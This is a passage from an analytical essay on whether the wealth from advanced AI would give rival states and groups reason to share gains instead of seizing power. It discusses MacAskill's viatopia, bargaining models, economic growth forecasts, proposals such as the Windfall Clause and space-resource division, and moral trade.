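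MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, gave two replies in a podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He argued that the people who win absolute power are not a random sample, citing Stalin, Hitler and Mao. He also argued that people with total power are less likely to reflect well, because good reflection tends to come from dealing with others. Both replies are strongest when the winner is a single ruler. A victorious alliance of democracies would still have opposition parties and a critical press, at least at first, so it might reflect nearly as well after winning as before.

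The example also assumes that losing is worth nothing, which a group with doubts may not believe. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that it would come to endorse its rival's programme. A future under the rival is then worth 0.2, and a group certain to win now should tolerate up to a 50% risk of pre-emption, rather than 40%. Doubt therefore makes losing less frightening as well as victory less attractive, although it can't remove every reason rival states have to fear a first move by the other.

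### MacAskill's "viatopia"

Groups that decide to wait need some idea of what to build in the meantime. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026), MacAskill uses the word for a stage from which a society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if no one yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers climb to before choosing a direction. In one version, the "long reflection" that he and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed earlier, people keep the world safe and stable while they debate what the best society would be.

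MacAskill borrows an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's list of "societal primary goods", which would help a society whatever its aims, contains:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
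- the ability to benefit from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk.

He adds conditions that would help a society steer well. The society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, hold public debates in which better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that help people achieve what they value. These arrangements also have to be stable enough that no one can easily overturn them.

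The Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), defines viatopia more exactly in a footnote. A viatopia's expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society equally likely to lead to a best feasible future or a worthless one would therefore qualify, though a party deciding whether to wait would want to know much more about the worthless future.

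MacAskill credits Drexler with the argument that abundance gives rivals a reason to cooperate and each accept a share of it. MacAskill adds a reason not to permanently fix how anyone uses their share. He notes that many past utopias look dystopian now, and he expects today's to look just as bad to our descendants. A permanent rule written today would probably preserve some of today's moral errors.

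The same reasoning supports explicitly temporary commitments, such as a ten-year treaty that lapses unless both sides renew it. A party that expects its views to change can sign such a treaty more easily than a permanent one, and a party that dislikes the terms can wait for the renewal date instead of fighting now. In the interview, MacAskill agreed with a comparison to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed procedures but left room for debate, experiment and amendment. A constitution that gave one family absolute power would have been just as firm a settlement but left far less room to change course.

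If a treaty has an expiry date, the parties also have to agree on what happens if they fail to renew it. If all the rules lapse, whichever side is stronger on that date can refuse to sign unless it gets better terms. If the old rules continue until everyone agrees on new ones, whoever benefits from them can block any change and make the temporary treaty permanent.

### Criticism of the proposal

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that viatopia might be trivial, since anyone who wants a very good future will want to reach a state that leads to one. MacAskill replied that he meant it as a framework but that it has practical consequences. Someone who deals only with the most urgent current problems might rush to build advanced AI because it could cure diseases sooner, while someone aiming for viatopia might accept a slower path to reduce the risk of locking in a bad future.

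In the comments on the forum post, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The list of societal primary goods is a fairly good answer, since people with very different ideals can agree that they want to avoid nuclear war. MacAskill's conditions for steering well are harder to defend. Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, that most lack the cognitive capacity or a good enough philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that AI seems unlikely to help enough. He thought the proposal would need a breakthrough in how to reason about philosophical questions that was convincing enough for everyone to accept.

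If reflection worked less well, the option value would be smaller but would not disappear. If the group in the example would find better values in only half the cases where its present programme is mistaken, waiting would be worth 0.8s(1 − r). With a 20% risk of pre-emption, the break-even chance of success for a group with linear values would fall from 0.74 to 0.59. Wei Dai's objection would be decisive only if people learned nothing, or if reflection made their values worse by their own standards.

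Reflection could also drive the parties further apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people agree about health and wealth today partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With enough technology, someone who valued only pleasure might design a life of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who valued satisfying preferences might consider almost worthless. They compare this to people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Each party could still learn what it wanted and pursue it within its own share, so the case for waiting does not depend on eventual agreement. But after thirty years of reflection, the parties might find it harder to renew a treaty than it was to sign the first one.

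Tristan Katz objected to presenting a positive vision at all. He argued that the priority should be to delay the transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every domain) until people can make it safe, if the transition carries immense risks. Jonas Hallgren replied that this assumes delay is possible, and that people often find it easier to act on a positive aim than on a warning. Katz's objection matters for the wider argument because rivals can postpone a conflict of values without postponing AI, and an agreement to share the gains might encourage them to build it faster.

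### What happens while the parties wait

Waiting is worse for those who suffer in the meantime. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate change, in which a government that waits for better science allows more warming, and some of the damage may be irreversible. In the example, if the group has logarithmic utility, an 80% chance of winning and a 20% risk of pre-emption, waiting is worth 0.74 and seizing control 0.48. Seizing control would therefore be better only if the harm during the wait exceeded a quarter of the value of the whole future.

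A few decades of harm will seldom matter much to someone who adds up value over a very long future, but not everyone reasons this way about cruelty. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that by 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. A hen in a cage now gains nothing from a wiser decision in thirty years, and someone who believes it is wrong to tolerate her suffering for the sake of later benefits will not accept that the calculation settles the matter. The parties can reduce the harm from waiting by acting at once on what they already agree about, such as curing diseases and ending extreme poverty. The remaining harm then falls mainly on those whose suffering the parties still disagree about, including animals and perhaps digital minds, who cannot bargain for themselves.

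Someone also has to govern during the interval. In the interview, MacAskill asked how widely a viatopia should distribute power, whether AI systems and future generations should have a say, and when and how it should make its biggest decisions, whether by voting or through markets. He favours distributing power widely, although many people who worry about existential risk would prefer a few actors, or even one, to guide the world through a dangerous period. These are themselves disputes about values, and the parties can't postpone all of them. A majority could, for instance, ban activities that it cares little about but that a minority considers essential to a good future.

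Even if a government treats everyone equally in the interim, the balance between value systems might shift. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who care about the distant future may save more and have more children, so their share of wealth and population could grow without coercion. A movement that expects its own share to shrink therefore has a reason to fight early.

Temporary arrangements can also become permanent. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim unowned resources in the solar system and gain permanent material superiority. An interim agreement would need to prevent such claims or divide the resources from the start. MacAskill's conditions are also in tension, because he wants many futures to stay possible and wants the institutions protecting them to be hard to overturn. If those institutions control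 police and armies made up of AI systems, the people running them may be able to ignore the date their authority ends. An expiry date therefore protects the other parties only if they keep enough power to enforce it.

### The timing of the bargain

The parties may also get different results depending on whether they bargain before or after they become rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss people with quasilinear preferences, who value each extra unit of some goods much less than the last but value other goods in proportion to their quantity. Such a person might want a comfortable life first and then spend everything else on monuments, with the thousandth monument worth as much to them as the first. If they bargain now, comforts alone might give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they have only monuments left to bargain over, and a limited number no longer satisfies them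 so easily.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory that chooses the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. Suppose two parties start with 1 unit each and will eventually divide 10,000. One values every unit equally. The other spends its first 1,000 units on comforts, from which it gets logarithmic utility, and the rest on monuments, which give it 0.001 of utility per unit. If they bargain at the start, the second party gets about 2,050 units, or 20% of the total. If they wait until each has 1,000 units and then bargain over the remaining 8,000, each ends up with 5,000.

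The early bargain leaves far more for the party with linear values, which could make it easier to keep that party in the negotiation. But the effect nearly disappears when the total is much larger. With 100,000 units to divide, the party that wants comforts and monuments gets 47% even in an early bargain, because the monuments it could build with that much matter far more to it than the comforts. Early bargaining therefore helps most with people whose interest in anything beyond comfort is very weak relative to the total being divided.

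The calculation also assumes that without an early deal both parties stay where they started. If the second party expects to become rich anyway, it will prefer to wait for 50% in the later bargain. Drexler's argument is stronger if rivals believe that conflict could destroy the expansion, because a party that might otherwise get nothing has more reason to accept 20% now.

The case for bargaining early also conflicts with the case for leaving values open. Moorhouse and MacAskill think reflection with the help of superintelligence could make people more likely to adopt linear values. A religious community might happily give up its claim to distant galaxies today and conclude thirty years later that it should have filled them with worshippers. A temporary agreement would let it reopen the question, but the parties would then renegotiate after becoming rich, which bargaining early was meant to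 avoid. They might do better to guarantee everyone a comfortable share permanently and make only the rules for distant resources temporary, although parties with linear values could still fight over most of what they care about.

An early bargain also has to hold until the wealth arrives. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* considers agreements made now about the world after artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). It notes that if governments distribute future resources instead of auctioning them, most people's wealth will come as a windfall, and courts in common-law countries typically don't enforce contracts over future income. People who traded away part of their windfall might have to rely on private arbitration, with AI systems helping to enforce the result.

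## Whether the gains would come, and whether every party would get a share

Nobody knows how long rivals would have to wait for the wealth. A thousandfold expansion would take 26 years at 30% growth a year, which economists often call explosive, and about 200 years at Drexler's ordinary rate of 3.5%. Leaders might plan around an expansion that takes 26 years, but few would risk much for one that takes 200. Even if the wealth comes soon, the owners of the machines could keep nearly all of it, leaving everyone else almost no share to protect by keeping the peace.

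### Growth forecasts

The lowest forecasts come from economists who start with the tasks AI can already help with. According to Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI could affect 20% of US work tasks, that firms would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%. On those figures, productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade. Using similar methods, the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated in September 2025 that AI would raise US output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

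The highest forecasts come from models in which AI takes over most work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a feedback loop in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI perform more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. In the model, economic growth reaches between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), by two researchers who worked on GATE, reports that growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it has automated between 50% and 70%. After they added cautious investors, workers who could not change jobs and companies that captured only part of the value of their research, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

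Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's dates. With its default settings, the model predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they call far too aggressive to be plausible, and implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They conclude that economists should not be confident about whether explosive growth will happen.

In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) get both slow and explosive growth from a single model. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If AI continues that pattern, growth in US income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before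 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result shows only that growth eventually becomes too fast for the model to describe.

Forecasters expect much less growth than models of explosive growth predict. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the US economy. The median economist expected 2.5% growth. The survey also described a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work and robots can help in any home or factory. Even in that scenario, the median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% among 64 economists and 5.3% among 47 AI specialists.

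Forecasts that compare different kinds of AI fall in between. RAND, a research organisation, found that US growth would average 3.8 percentage points more a year if AI could fully replace workers than if it only assisted them, assuming the technology is safe and works as intended. Oxford Economics, a consultancy, expects fast adoption to raise world growth in the 2030s from 2.4% to nearly 3%, or to 2.8% if displaced workers struggle to find new jobs and buy less.

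The table shows how long an economy would take to grow if it stayed at each rate. The 18% figure comes from Cunningham's summary of a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI automates all work within 20 years.

| Growth a year | Example | Tenfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median economist, US | 93 years | 280 years |
| 3.5% | Median economist, rapid scenario | 67 years | 201 years |
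| 5.3% | Median AI specialist, rapid scenario | 45 years | 134 years |
| 12% | GATE with extra obstacles, 40% of tasks automated | 20 years | 61 years |
| 18% | Korinek and Suh | 14 years | 42 years |
| 30% | GATE, 50–70% of tasks automated | 9 years | 26 years |

The tenfold column matters more for Drexler's argument, because the first factor of ten accounts for most of the rise in the break-even probability when failure would destroy the expansion. Growth of 12% a year would produce a tenfold expansion in about 20 years, and so give leaders most of the restraint he hopes for.

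The parties would gain very little in the economists' rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, calculates that 3.5% growth would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than 2.5% growth would. If a party that tried to seize control and failed would lose only that extra 25%, while ordinary growth continued, a 28% chance of success would be enough to justify trying, assuming logarithmic utility.

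### Why the forecasts differ

Some of the disagreement is about which AI systems to consider. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the low estimates cover only what recent models such as GPT-4 can do, whereas the high estimates assume artificial general intelligence. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so estimates based on such models can't show that later systems will have small effects. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long run remained after they told everyone to assume the same highly capable AI. The economists in their survey expected that slow adoption, infrastructure shortages and political resistance would hold growth back.

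The other main dispute is about bottlenecks. If a hospital has software that diagnoses every patient instantly but no more nurses than before, it can treat only a few more patients. Economists measure how far more of one task can make up for too little of another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited output from some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti show that if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output grows by a factor of

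(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They use σ = 0.3. GATE's default setting is equivalent to about 0.6, which makes bottlenecks much weaker.

| σ | Output if machines do a third of the economy perfectly | Share they must do perfectly for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 99.99999% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 times | 99% |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 90% |

Jones and Tonetti assume that pay for purely mental work makes up roughly a third of the economy. With their value of σ, AI that did all of that work perfectly and for free would raise output by less than a fifth. These estimates cover one-off gains and leave out the effects of displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks and owners reinvesting their profits, so actual growth could be faster. Still, unless σ is well above the values in either model, machines would have to do almost everything before Drexler's thousandfold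 expansion could happen.

Bottlenecks may also make the transition more dangerous. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that an economy has to automate nearly all of its weak links before growth takes off, but an attacker needs to break only one. AI that is superhuman at software engineering and ordinary at everything else would add little to output, yet someone could use it to hack a virology lab. Rival states might therefore get new weapons long before they get the wealth that is supposed to make them cautious.

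#### Whether AI can speed up its own development

AI that improves AI research could shorten all these timescales. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. For this to happen, a 1% improvement in algorithms must raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, once all the feedback is counted. They estimate that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI performance, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, but it has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

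They also warn that the acceleration could be narrow. AI might become very good at optimising AI companies' benchmarks without becoming much better at running a farm or a hospital. Shortages of data, computing power for experiments or good human judgement could also weaken the loop as it speeds up.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the time needed for each round of improvement quickly shrinks towards zero. If every new generation of AI takes at least three months to train, progress could be faster than exponential but would remain finite. This barely weakens Drexler's argument, which depends on a large expansion within a leader's planning horizon, not an infinite one.

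#### Robots, energy and materials

GATE treats AI software as a perfect substitute for human labour, but Epoch AI acknowledges that much of the work would also need robots. Jones and Tonetti think that for decades people will still do some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia who is confused at night. Even excellent robots would take time to build. If factories made a million general-purpose robots next year and doubled their output every year, they would take about 12 years to make one for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

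*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates two reasons why people might keep doing physical work. If computing power is limited, people may keep some jobs because automating them would take too much of it. With unlimited computing power, they would keep only essential jobs that no amount of computing could automate. The first reason weakens as computing power grows, so a growth explosion is much harder to rule out over a century than over a decade.

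Energy may be the firmest limit on a thousandfold expansion. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. At today's ratio of energy to output, a thousandfold economy would use 20,000 terawatts, and its waste heat would add around 39 watts to every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is about ten times the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A tenfold economy would add only about 0.4 watts per square metre. The larger expansion would therefore have to use far less energy for each unit of output or take place mostly in space. Drexler seems to have the second in mind when he refers to energy on the scale of the solar system.

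O'Neill and colleagues expect explosive growth to be catastrophic for the environment, and they doubt that efficiency will solve the problem. When a factory needs less energy for each product, its owners tend to make more products, which uses up much of the saving. If growth did cause such damage, people who depend on fisheries or farmland could lose from an expansion that made the world as a whole far richer.

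### Gains that could compensate the losers

Economists call a change a *potential Pareto improvement* if the winners gain enough to compensate all the losers and still be better off. It becomes an actual Pareto improvement only if the winners do compensate the losers.

In the main scenario for artificial general intelligence in Korinek and Suh's model, growth reaches 18% a year, but wages fall by about 85%. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. If output grows tenfold and wages fall by 85%, workers receive 9 and owners receive 991. The owners could restore the workers' old income by giving up about 5% of their own. If output grew by only a quarter and wages fell by the same amount, the owners would have to give up 44%.

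Abundance therefore makes compensation cheap, which supports Drexler's view that sharing gets easier as the total grows. But the model doesn't require the owners to pay it. A worker who expects to end up with 15% of their old income would be better off after even a failed revolt, if it stopped the expansion and left everyone where they began, so Drexler's case for restraint works only for parties that expect to gain.

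Jones and Tonetti's results suggest that the largest gains could go to the fewest people. In their model, if machines eventually do everything, growth explodes and owners of capital end up with all the income. If people are always needed for some essential tasks, workers end up with nearly all the income, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at those tasks. In a third version, where the set of human tasks keeps shrinking but never disappears, capital's share of income settles at about 36%, and growth can still explode if machines improve fast enough.

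In that third version, workers would do very well, because the world would become enormously rich and they would get nearly two-thirds of the income. However, the model assumes that any worker can move into any remaining task and do it equally well. If the last human tasks were delicate business deals and professional sport, two examples from Jones and Tonetti, few people could do them.

Forecasters expect some concentration, but much less than in the extreme cases. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues thought that in the rapid scenario the richest 10% of households would hold 80% of US wealth by 2050. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of the decline, or roughly 10 million lost jobs.

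### How workers and weaker states could lose their bargaining power

Workers have usually won a share of new wealth because elites needed their labour, taxes and military service. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that capable AI and humanoid robots would end this dependence, leaving elites with no reason to support a universal basic income and an incentive to undo earlier reforms such as public education. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic, and thinks total output might even shrink if people stopped learning skills and were replaced by machines.

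Carvalho probably underrates habit, law and sympathy. Rich countries pay pensions to people who will never work again, and most voters support these pensions. But pensioners can vote, and the officials who count the votes still depend on many other people to do their jobs. His mechanism would be most dangerous where rulers already face few elections and AI could replace the police and army as well as the workforce.

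Weaker states could lose their bargaining power in a similar way. Many poor countries have grown by selling the products of cheap labour, and they'd have less to offer if machines became cheaper than their workers. Carvalho expects a few companies in the United States and China to control much of the world's mental labour. Those companies could pressure a government by cutting off its access, which he compares to a national strike. O'Neill and colleagues add that poorer countries already supply much of the material and the insecure, low-paid data work behind AI, while a few companies in rich countries capture the value. A country with rare minerals or a vital chip factory would keep some leverage, at least until its rivals found another supplier.

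In the two-party model, a weak party might accept very little. With logarithmic utility and only a 1% chance of winning a fight that might destroy a thousandfold expansion, it would settle for 0.05% of the total, compared with about 2% if its chances were even. The 0.05% share would leave it only 8% better off than today in a world a thousand times richer. The deal would still be a Pareto improvement, but Drexler's definition requires it to be reasonably fair, and few people would call it that. Workers and poor states therefore have good reason to negotiate while others still need them.

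### Proposals for guaranteeing shares

Several proposals would make sharing the gains an obligation. They differ in who would owe the money and who could enforce payment.

| Proposal | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | Profits above a very high threshold | Courts with power over the company |
| Benefit-sharing between states | The leading AI states or their companies | A condition written into a treaty | Other states, if they control something the leaders need |
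| Public ownership stakes | Other shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys in | Dividends or a sale of shares | The company's home government and courts |
| Division of space resources | Whoever could otherwise have claimed them first | Extraction or settlement | States that can reach and defend the resources |

#### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a proposal for AI companies to sign a binding promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gives the example of a company whose profits reach 1% of world output. Companies might sign because the promise costs them nothing unless they become richer than any company in history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea, and Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI developed it in a 2020 report,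 according to the forum entry *Windfall Clause*.

That threshold is high for a scheme meant to help everyone. One per cent of world output is a little over $1 trillion, so even if a company gave away all its profits at that level, each person would get about $140. The clause would matter to most people only if profits went far beyond the threshold, and by then the company would have a strong motive to avoid paying. The AI researcher Jan Leike observed in a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid one year's payment.

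*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post on English law, identified another weakness, that courts might have no satisfactory remedy if a developer broke its promise. The author shelved the project in 2023. A related proposal, the Windfall Trust, would give the money a permanent owner. In *Windfall Trust*, a recorded Foresight Institute talk, Anna Yelizarova describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first. Such a trust might be able to sue on behalf of people who would otherwise have no standing in court, but it would still need a court that could make the company obey.

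Companies have also dropped similar promises before the promises took effect. From 2019, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In May 2025 it announced that it would move to ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the old structure had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate. Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued two of the others, claiming that the restructuring breached a charitable trust (Kahn, 2026, *Musk's court fight against OpenAI produces more heat than light*).

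OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also had a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. The clause appears to have ended in April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The two companies could remove it without asking anyone else. A Windfall Clause would be just as easy to remove unless outsiders had a legal right to block changes.

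#### Benefit-sharing between states

A treaty could bind a government as well as its companies. O'Neill and colleagues want governments to treat AI as a commons, a resource that people own and manage together. Neither this proposal nor Forethought's call for early power-sharing agreements settles what would happen if the strongest state stopped paying, as it might once it no longer feared the others.

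No court can make a leading state keep a promise to share its gains, but a form of payment that is hard to take back can partly make up for this. The leading state can withhold money it has promised. If it promises access to AI systems in its own data centres, the other country would become more dependent than before, and the leading state could still switch the systems off. A data centre in the receiving country, running software that the country's own engineers can maintain, would be harder to take back. But the leading state would be more reluctant to build one, because a rival could use the same machines to design weapons.

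Payments under a treaty could begin once AI companies' revenue passed an agreed share of world output. Outsiders could check that more easily than a claim that someone had built artificial general intelligence. A company might still hide profits or move them abroad, so the treaty would have to give other governments access to its accounts.

#### Public ownership stakes

A government that owns part of an AI company receives dividends like any other shareholder, without waiting for a special trigger. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) calculates when such income could pay for broad transfers, which depends on how capable AI becomes, how much of the economy it can automate and how much of the resulting profit the public captures. In the worked example above, a public claim on 5% of all capital income would be enough to restore workers' wages after tenfold growth. A stake in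 a few AI companies would cover much less if most of the profits went to landowners or to firms that used the technology.

The scheme works best for citizens of the countries where the AI companies are based. An American public fund would owe nothing to a textile worker in Bangladesh who lost her job to American robots. Her government could buy shares in AI companies now, while it can still afford some, which would give it a claim on the profits under ordinary property law. But a company's home government could freeze those shares if it became hostile.

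Voters and experts also disagree about how to share the gains within a country. Among the economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37% supported a universal basic income. The general public favoured both. Retraining makes sense if plenty of tasks are still left for people, as in the slow forecasts, but it would do little for workers in the fully automated economy that produces the largest gains.

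#### Space resources

Nobody owns the resources beyond Earth yet, so states could divide them without taking anything from a present owner. These resources are also far larger than Earth's. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and an equal share for each person alive would be more than 2,000 times humanity's current energy use. A leading power could give away half of the total and lose little that it values, unless it valued energy in proportion to its quantity.

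Existing law leaves it mostly open how gains from space would be shared. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space but doesn't make clear who owns what a company extracts there. A US law of 2015 lets American citizens own the space resources they obtain. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls for equitable sharing of the benefits, but the United States, Russia and China have not ratified it.

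A new agreement could give each state a fixed percentage in advance, or auction the rights and distribute the proceeds. An auction would raise money early, when poor countries need it most, but bidders would pay little for asteroids they might not reach for decades. Fixed percentages would protect poor countries from selling too cheaply, but those countries would still need a way to reach their share or someone willing to work it for them. Only states with spacecraft could stop a trespasser. States without spacecraft would have to rely on disagreements among the space powers, each of which might prefer a neutral owner to a rival.

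## Values a share can satisfy and values that always want more

An equal share of the solar system's energy would give any state far more than it needed to feed, house and heal its citizens, but the state might still want the rest. A community that wants a comfortable life for its members has a satiable value, because extra energy adds little once everyone has a good home, good doctors and plenty of free time. A total utilitarian, who wants to maximize total wellbeing, has a linear value, because twice the energy could support twice as many happy beings.

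The utilitarian would not soon run out of uses for energy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) estimate in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that spacecraft from Earth could eventually reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, enough to support about 10³⁵ human lives. Abundance does little to restrain parties with linear values, so Drexler's argument depends on how many rivals have satiable values and on what the two groups can offer each other.

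### What a small fraction could buy

Bostrom and colleagues argue that a very rich society could satisfy many values almost completely with a tiny part of its income. In their example, 5% of world output would fund a basic income of $40,000 a year for every person if output were 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, which is about six doublings. Reaching that level would take less than 40 years at 12% annual growth and more than a century at 3.5%.

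Even smaller fractions could matter a great deal. If world output grew a thousandfold, 0.1% of it would equal everything the world produces now, so the choice between giving away 0.1% and giving nothing could decide whether billions of people lived well. The same choice by a poor state makes little difference to the world's poor.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe a government that cares mostly about what consumers want and only slightly about animals. While the country is poor, the government allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. As the country gets richer, the extra cost of kinder farming matters less, and the government eventually legislates against factory farms. It would do so sooner if it cared more about animals, and never if it did not care about them at all.

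They conclude that in a very rich world, the priority is to keep generosity above zero. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter used in mathematics for a very small quantity. This could happen if many actors with different values each kept some influence, or if a single dominant actor were slightly generous. The second arrangement is compatible with a seizure of control, but it leaves everyone else dependent on the ruler's sympathies. A ruler who gave 0.1% to science and the arts and nothing to a despised minority would be generous overall, but the minority could still starve. Sharing power widely is safer, because a group can use its own small share to satisfy a value that requires few resources, whether or not anyone sympathizes.

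The argument covers only values that have a little support, face no direct opposition and compete with more popular values only for resources. A monastery that wants land and quiet meets these conditions, but a movement that wants everyone to live by its rules does not, even if the rules would require few resources.

The desire for power may be satiable too, at least for most people. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They offer this as plausible but cite no survey. People who compete to lead states are also probably not typical.

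### Trade between moral views

Rivals can also gain by trading something they value little for something they value a lot. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the purest cases, each side thinks the exchange makes the world better by its own moral standards.

His main example is two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to help the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor by giving up food that he finds only a bit more convenient than vegetarian food.

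People can trade even on an issue where they want opposite things. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause, and should still accept the deal if they value a dollar for Oxfam more than 25 cents for that cause. Rival powers that spend heavily to cancel out each other's influence could make similar bargains on a much larger scale.

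Some choices are hard to divide, and for these Ord suggests a gamble. Suppose two groups could work together on one group's project or separately on their own projects. Each values teamwork on its own project at 16, teamwork on the other's project at 9, and working separately at 10. Neither would simply join the other's project, but a coin toss to choose the joint project is worth 12.5 to each. If the choice will recur, they could take turns instead. The group whose project goes ahead could also compensate the other, for example by donating to a charity the other group supports.

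Moral trade is rare today, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on it. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes, but several closed for fear of prosecution. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal. In 2012 the site Repledge planned to match opposing donations to the Republicans and Democrats and send the money to charity instead. It closed before completing any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

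Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust. Paul could secretly eat meat, though inspections or a deposit would help. Victoria would find it harder to know whether Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, in which case she would be paying for nothing. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust, and thinks contract law cannot solve it. Payments could also encourage bad behaviour, since someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop.

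#### Dividing the galaxies

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill apply moral trade to the whole reachable universe. Suppose most people have fairly ordinary moral views and would be almost completely satisfied with a flourishing civilisation of a familiar kind, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, each side gets a future close to the best possible by its own standard. The Milky Way contains a few hundred billion stars, so on the estimate above the utilitarians would give up less than a millionth of the total.

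The utilitarians might reach this arrangement even from a weak position. If they owned 1% of everything, including 1% of the Milky Way, they could trade their nearby stars for distant galaxies that the majority had no use for. The number of galaxies they got would depend on bargaining, and a majority that knew how much the utilitarians wanted them could insist on giving up fewer. The majority would also have to be indifferent to what happened in those galaxies. If it thought it wrong to fill them with identical blissful minds, it might refuse any trade.

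Groups may also differ in which places they value, how soon they want resources and how much risk they will accept. A group that wants rocky planets to live on could trade with one that wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. People who want to help those alive today could sell claims to distant resources to a group that does not mind waiting.

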